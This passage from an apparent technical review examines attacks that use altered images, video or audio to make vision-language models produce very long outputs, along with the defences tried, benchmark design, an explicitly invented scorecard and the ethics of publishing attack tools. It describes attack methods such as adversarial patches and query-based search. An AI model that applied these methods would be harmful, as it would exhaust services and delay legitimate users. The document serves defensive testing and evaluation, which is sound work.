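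The simulated server processes one image at a time, and each takes about equally long. On an LVLM server, an attacked request can take 50 times as long as an ordinary one, so permits would have to represent output tokens, or cache memory multiplied by the time a request occupies it. The operator would also need a low-compute substitute for refused answers, such as a short caption from a smaller model. A caption might satisfy someone browsing holiday photographs, but not someone who needs a contract transcribed.

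## What red-teaming covers, what it omits and what a framework would need

Few of the defences described so far have been tested against altered images on an LVLM, and where one was, the attacker did not adapt to it. When Gao and colleagues presented RECITE in 2025, they argued that red-teaming for resource consumption had mainly overlooked images. But researchers have published image attacks since 2022, and an operator choosing a defence now has more use for tests of existing attacks and defences than for new attacks.

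### Were images overlooked?

The claim is wrong if taken literally. Chen and colleagues slowed image-captioning models in 2022, and Gu and colleagues note that later researchers reused their benchmark. Verbose Images and Verbose Samples followed in 2024, and the latter attacked three models that take video. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list 13 attacks on multimodal and vision systems. Seven make a model write more text about a picture or video, and most of the others slow object detectors or image classifiers.

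The claim is fairer if it means that these attacks have received little attention. Gu and colleagues find that surveys of attacks on vision-language models cover jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safety training), backdoors and patches, but largely omit attacks that lengthen a model's output, such as verbose images. General surveys of language-model security cover denial of service only in the serving system.

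Counting attacks is also a poor way to judge how well prepared operators are. Operators need to know whether a given defence would have stopped an attack and whether the model's developer repeats the test for each new release, and demonstrating another attack on LLaVA-1.5 would not establish either.

### Video, sound and mixed inputs

VidDoS attacks models that accept video, using a single patch that is prepared in advance and works on clips the attacker has not seen. Gu and colleagues report that across three models it made answers more than 205 times as long and response times more than 15 times as long. If both figures came from the same model, the earlier formula for amplifying one stage of a request implies that writing the answer would normally take only about 7 per cent of the response time. Encoding the frames would presumably take most of the rest. Estimating the delay from output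 length alone would then overstate it about 14-fold.

The closest evidence for sound is SlothSpeech, which makes small changes to a recording so that a speech recogniser keeps transcribing, causing delays of up to 40 times the normal. Because a speech recogniser only transcribes, this result does not show how a model that answers spoken questions would behave.

Some attacks change the image and the prompt together. One of these, Verbose-Text Induction, made a model generate more than 10,000 tokens in response to a single request. Ni and colleagues also change both inputs. Zhang and colleagues find that most multimodal work still alters only one kind of input at a time.

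The table compares these attacks with the defence trials. The white-box label for the video, audio and mixed attacks is partly inferred from how they work.

| Input | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks | Defences tried | Adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | Several, including Verbose Images, LingoLoop and RECITE | VLMInferSlow, ChronoPatch | Repetition penalties, early stopping, image transformations, output caps | None on an LVLM in either survey |
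| Video | Verbose Samples, VidDoS | None in either survey | None in either survey | None in either survey |
| Audio | SlothSpeech, on speech recognition | None in either survey | None in either survey | None in either survey |
| Image and prompt together | Verbose-Text Induction, Ni and colleagues' attack | None in either survey | None in either survey | None in either survey |

Defences for still images may need too much computation to be practical for video. A purifier that redraws each input image would have to redraw 600 frames for a ten-minute video sampled at one frame per second.

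Even in the row for still images, all results on commercial services come from the ChronoPatch experiment. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers usually compare different sizes of one model family rather than successive generations, so it is hard to tell whether newer models resist these attacks any better.

### What the surveys found about defences

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues concluded that defences built specifically to stop runaway generation were largely absent for multimodal models. Their tables list two multimodal defences, neither built for that purpose. CAR saves tokens on ordinary questions by reasoning at length only when the model's confidence is low, and Underload retrains object detectors, which do not generate text.

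Methods like CAR reduce average resource use. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them from security defences, which have to work against someone who is trying to increase it. A method that greatly reduces average resource use can still fail against such an attacker. For example, if CAR bases the length of reasoning on the model's uncertainty, an attacker might look for images that make the model more uncertain.

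Gu and colleagues reviewed a wider field in September 2026. Their table of defences has 24 entries, some covering several methods, and classifies each by what its developers or testers measured. Only 11 entries are based on direct measurements of delay, energy, computation or serving capacity, and none of these concerns an image that lengthens an LVLM's answer. The other 13 include methods that researchers had tested only for preventing wrong answers, or had designed to save money.

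Both verdicts leave out the small defence trials in attack papers, such as those for RECITE and LingoLoop. Xing and colleagues ran six more against ChronoPatch. An operator can learn something from these trials, but the attack's designers also chose the defences and their settings, and had little reason to tune a defence until it worked.

Gu and colleagues also found no end-to-end evaluation of any defence, meaning a test that sends an attack through at least two stages of a system and measures both resource use and the final outcome, such as the number of useful requests completed. The nearest example comes from AESOP, an attack on pipelines in which one model's output determines which models run next. With batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds in place, the pipeline either slowed from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs a second or discarded 96.7 per cent of its data. Measuring only speed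 or only data loss could have made the defences look successful.

The survey contradicts itself on adaptive attacks. Its summary of defences states that none has been tested against an adaptive latency attacker, but the same chapter describes the GateDrain experiment, in which adaptive attacks defeated all twelve image-transformation settings. There is therefore slightly more evidence than the summary suggests, and it is more discouraging, though it comes from an image classifier rather than an LVLM.

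### From a named risk to a routine test

The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that separates integrity, availability and confidentiality. Latency attacks belong under availability. Gu and colleagues describe the 2023 edition as purely definitional, with availability as one small category. The software-security organisation OWASP lists the risk for language-model applications under "unbounded consumption", which Gu and colleagues cite as standards-level recognition.

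Naming the risk puts it on an operator's checklist, as does an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. To run a test, the operator still has to choose images, a cap and a threshold for what counts as too long.

Open-source red-teaming tools such as garak, PyRIT and promptfoo send test inputs to a model and score its responses. Before relying on one to test for resource consumption attacks, an operator should check that it can send images, that it records response time and every generated token, including hidden ones, and that it stores the output token limit with each result. The scoring rule matters most, because a rule that checks only for answer quality or only for harmful content can miss the attack.

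A system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a new model, could show that the developer tested for resource consumption attacks if it gave the lengths of the model's answers to altered images under a stated cap. A statement that the developer had tested for denial of service would not be enough, because it could refer to tests with floods of ordinary requests.

Bug-bounty rules set out what outside researchers may test in return for a reward. A company has good reason to forbid denial-of-service tests on a live service, since they can slow it down for paying customers. But a blanket ban would also cover a single request with an altered image and a cap of 1,000 tokens, even though such a request harms nobody. The company could permit tests within a fixed token budget, or provide a separate copy of the service for testing.

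The two surveys cover published research, so they cannot show what companies test in private. Neither survey reports tests for resource consumption attacks, which is weak evidence that no developer runs them. A customer who wants assurance therefore has to ask developers for their results or run a test independently.

Machine learning already has methods for testing slowness before release. DeepPerform treats the problem as ordinary software performance testing. It trains a generator to produce inputs that bring an adaptive network close to its slowest behaviour.

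### Two text benchmarks and an image version

Two benchmarks for text models measure excessive output directly. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) measures how often harmless plain-text prompts lead to abnormally long answers. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Guo, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2025) evaluates how well attackers who see only a model's responses can use prompts to provoke long answers.

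An image benchmark would need both approaches. Following *BenchOverflow*, it would include unaltered pictures that naturally produce long answers, such as crowded street scenes, dense pages and tables with hundreds of cells. If a model writes 3,000 tokens about an ordinary photograph of a bookshelf, an attacker does not need to alter the image. The same pictures can also show whether a defence cuts off answers that users want.

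To test attacks, the benchmark needs to include, for each altered image, the unaltered original and several harmless variants, including one with random noise, one with compression and one with an unoptimised visible patch. The ChronoPatch tests on commercial services lacked such variants. The benchmark also needs questions that the attacker did not use when making the image, since LingoLoop's effect fell sharply when the question changed.

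A fixed set of altered images would be easy to share but would soon become a misleading test, because images made for one model often have no effect on another. Hidden Tail showed this even within one model family. Research on object detectors found a similar problem. According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues used their EVADE framework to rerun four published attacks with 15 models, seven hardware platforms and three datasets, producing 114 sets of altered images. None of the attacks transferred to another version or size of detector. A developer's new model could therefore get a perfect score on last year's images and still be vulnerable to images made for it.

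The benchmark should therefore make new images for each model it tests, which costs more. In one test, Xing and colleagues needed an average of about 960 queries per image on Qwen3-VL-8B. At that rate, 200 images would take 192,000 queries. If each response were capped at 1,024 tokens, the output would cost at most about $9,800 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens. A developer can easily afford that for each release, but a university group that wanted to compare ten services might not be able to.

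EVADE, which found little practical harm, also shows the value of having attacks tested by people who did not invent them. Nobody appears to have independently tested attacks on LVLMs in this way, and most of the effect sizes come from the attacks' designers.

### Settings to fix before the test

The report should give the output cap first, because the cap limits every factor the test can report. It should also give the temperature, any top-p setting, any repetition control, the exact question and the model version. InstructBLIP's results under Verbose Images depended heavily on such settings.

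The baseline needs as much care. Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor of an attacked input $x^{\text{adv}}$ as

$$\text{AF}=\frac{M(x^{\text{adv}})}{\operatorname{median}_{x_0\in B} M(x_0)}$$

where $M$ is whatever the test measures, such as tokens or seconds, and $B$ is a set of comparable ordinary inputs that the tester chooses in advance. If the attacker started from a known photograph, the clean original replaces the median. Suppose an attacked answer has 1,000 tokens. Measured against a 40-token caption of the original, the factor is 25. Against a set of detailed descriptions with a median of 400 tokens, it is 2.5. Either can be right, depending on what the service normally does.

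The tester must choose the comparison inputs without looking at the attacked result. If someone compared the 1,000-token answer only with ordinary answers of about that length, the factor would be close to 1 and the attack would seem to have no effect.

Gu and colleagues also warn against counting repeated timings of one image as separate attacks. Running the same image 100 times shows how much the measured time varies, but still tests only one image. Xing and colleagues averaged three runs for each delay, which reduces timing noise but doesn't increase the sample beyond 1,000 photographs per collection.

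A framework also needs to define a successful attack. In the ChronoPatch evaluation, an attack succeeds only if the answer reaches the token cap. BLIP-Large's captions under attack averaged 30 tokens with a cap of 512, so attacks on it almost never counted as successful, even though they made its captions noticeably longer. Reporting the full distribution of output lengths would show increases that fall short of the cap.

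A test should report an attack's effect and its visibility for the same images. Xing and colleagues report the same average answer length for Qwen3-VL-8B, 938.13 tokens, in their main results and for the first stage of their search alone. A second stage makes the patches fainter, and the paper measures visibility after that stage. For this model, the second stage keeps any image whose answer is at least roughly 800 tokens long, about twice the clean length. The longest answers and the faintest patches may therefore belong to different images.

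A larger permitted change also doesn't necessarily make a harder test. On the same model, patches covering 1 per cent of the image lengthened answers by 69 per cent, those covering 3 per cent by 111 per cent, and those covering 10 per cent by 88 per cent. With the same number of attempts, a search can do worse when it has more pixels to adjust. Testers should try several sizes and report the worst result.

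### Long answers and adaptive attackers

A defence that ends every answer after 50 tokens would do very well against any attack, but it would also cut off useful answers. To detect this, the test needs ordinary requests that require long answers, including some with legitimate repetition, such as timetables, price lists and forms. Testers should check the answers for missing lines and wrong numbers as well as for length.

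Testing more of these controls gives a tighter limit on how often a defence cuts off long answers. If it cuts off none of $n$, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at the 95 per cent confidence level. With no failures in 100 requests, the rate could therefore be 3 per cent, or 300 incomplete pages a day on a service that transcribes 10,000. With no failures in 3,000, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent.

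For every defence, the tester should repeat the attack's search with the defence switched on and the attacker's budget unchanged. The tester should also report results for images made before the defence was switched on, because many real attackers will reuse old images. The gap between the two results shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence. Gu and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker can measure response times, since a service can hardly hide them.

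If the adaptive search finds nothing, the defence has resisted only one method with one budget, and a better search may still succeed. An enforced cap is easier to check, because the tester only has to confirm that the software counts every generated token and stops at the limit.

Evaluations should report the resources an attacker uses alongside the damage, but Gu and colleagues find that most papers leave the attacker's resources out. They separate the resources used to develop an attack from those needed for each use, and they want failed attempts included. If an attacker uses 500 queries on each of ten images and only two work, each working image has taken 2,500 queries, not 500.

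### Measures at three levels

Zhang and colleagues propose that every study report at least one measure from each of three levels. They recommend output length and response time for the model, GPU and memory utilisation for the hardware, and throughput (the number of requests completed in a given time) for the service as a whole.

Measuring at several levels can show where an attack becomes less effective, for instance on a server with plenty of spare capacity. Output length is also easier to reproduce than time, because the same model with the same settings should produce about the same number of tokens on different hardware.

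Some of the proposed measures are not enough on their own. GPU utilisation barely changed when RECITE was used against LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the report should also include GPU time or energy per request. Throughput can also mislead if it counts the attacker's requests as completed work. Gu and colleagues prefer goodput, which counts only useful requests, and they ask for the delay to other users at the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles.

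Where answers have a deadline, they recommend using the absolute rise in missed deadlines rather than a ratio. If an attack raises the share of late answers from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 50, but only about one more answer in 200 is late. If the share rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the ratio is only 4, but 60 more answers in 200 are late.

The test should continue after the attack stops, because a server with a long queue can take minutes to recover, and customers who arrive during that time are also affected. The tester should also run all the defences together on a full copy of the service, to catch problems such as automatic retries of truncated answers.

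### A sample scorecard

The scorecard below is for an imaginary captioning service, and every number in it is invented. The service caps output at 512 tokens and has a rule that stops repetitive answers. The testers made 200 altered images without the rule and another 200 with it on. In the load tests, one request in ten was an attack.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Clean images | Attack, no defence | Attack, defence on, old images | Attack, defence on, adapted images |
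|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, tokens | 40 | 420 | 90 | 300 |
| Amplification factor | 1 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| Answers that reach the cap | 0% | 78% | 8% | 52% |
| Response time, one request at a time | 1.0 s | 8.6 s | 2.0 s | 6.2 s |
| KV cache at the end of an answer, tokens | 622 | 1,002 | 672 | 882 |
| Decoding capacity needed under load | 60% | 117% | 68% | 99% |
| Ordinary answers finished within 5 s under load | 99% | 31% | 98% | 64% |
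| Attacker's queries per working image | none | 800 | 800 | 2,400 |

The defence removes 87 per cent of the tokens added by the old images, and ordinary users notice almost nothing. It removes only 32 per cent of those added by adapted images. Each adapted image costs the attacker three times as much, which may deter someone who wants to annoy a competitor but probably not someone who can use the same image thousands of times.

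When one request in ten is an attack with a 420-token answer, the average output per request rises from 40 tokens to 78. Decoding normally uses 60 per cent of capacity, so it now needs 1.95 times that, or 117 per cent, and the queue grows for as long as the attack continues. With adapted images, decoding needs 99 per cent of capacity, so a small rise in ordinary traffic would overload the server.

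The testers also sent 300 requests for detailed descriptions, which normally produce answers of 200 to 450 tokens. All 300 answers finished with the defence off, but 18 (6 per cent) stopped early with it on. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between about 4 and 9 per cent.

The full scorecard supports a different cap for each task, whereas an operator who saw only the column for old images would probably just adopt the defence. With a 128-token cap on one-sentence captions, an attack on them could raise the capacity needed to at most 73 per cent, whether or not the images were adapted. Detailed descriptions could keep the 512-token cap, with a limit on how many each customer may run at once. The operator could then loosen or drop the repetition rule and so cut off fewer of the descriptions that customers asked for.

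### Publishing the attack tools

A framework needs working attacks, but publishing them also helps attackers. This concern is realistic, since Xing and colleagues adapted evolutionary search to images and cite Guo and colleagues' text benchmark as evidence that such a search can find inputs that trigger long answers. Their paper gives the full procedure and settings but does not mention warning the three companies whose services they tested.

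Attackers may also benefit sooner than defenders. An attacker can use a published search program the day it is released, while an operator has to choose a defence, test it on real documents and install it without breaking the service. Small organisations that run an open model with its default settings may never install one.

Zhang and colleagues accept in their survey's ethics statement that summarising attack mechanisms can spread understanding of the threats, and they describe only concepts and consequences, without usable instructions. This is sensible for a survey, but it does not settle what a testing framework should do, because an operator cannot run an adaptive test from a conceptual description.

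Supporters of publishing these attacks can argue that the basic ideas have been public since 2022, so one more paper helps a capable attacker little. This argument is more convincing for white-box attacks on old open models than for a method that needs only an ordinary account. They can also argue that a cap or token budget does not depend on secrecy, and that publication gives operators a reason to set one. Repetition rules and image filters lose much more of their effectiveness when attackers know about them.

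The parts of a framework carry different risks when published. The software that records tokens, time and memory is almost useless to an attacker, as is a collection of dense pages and crowded photographs for checking that defences still allow long answers. Developers can publish both with little hesitation, and current research lacks these parts most. Altered images that already work against a current commercial service carry the most risk, because anyone can use them without skill or expense. Researchers should give these images to the provider and publish only the measured effect, at least until the provider has responded.

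Search programs are the hard case because restricting them to approved testers would slow down casual attackers but also exclude many of the small operators who most need to test their own systems. One compromise is to publish versions that work only with open models on the user's own hardware, and to share versions for commercial services with their providers. A skilled programmer could adapt the public version to attack commercial services, so the restriction would give operators time to set sensible caps but would not keep the method from attackers for long.
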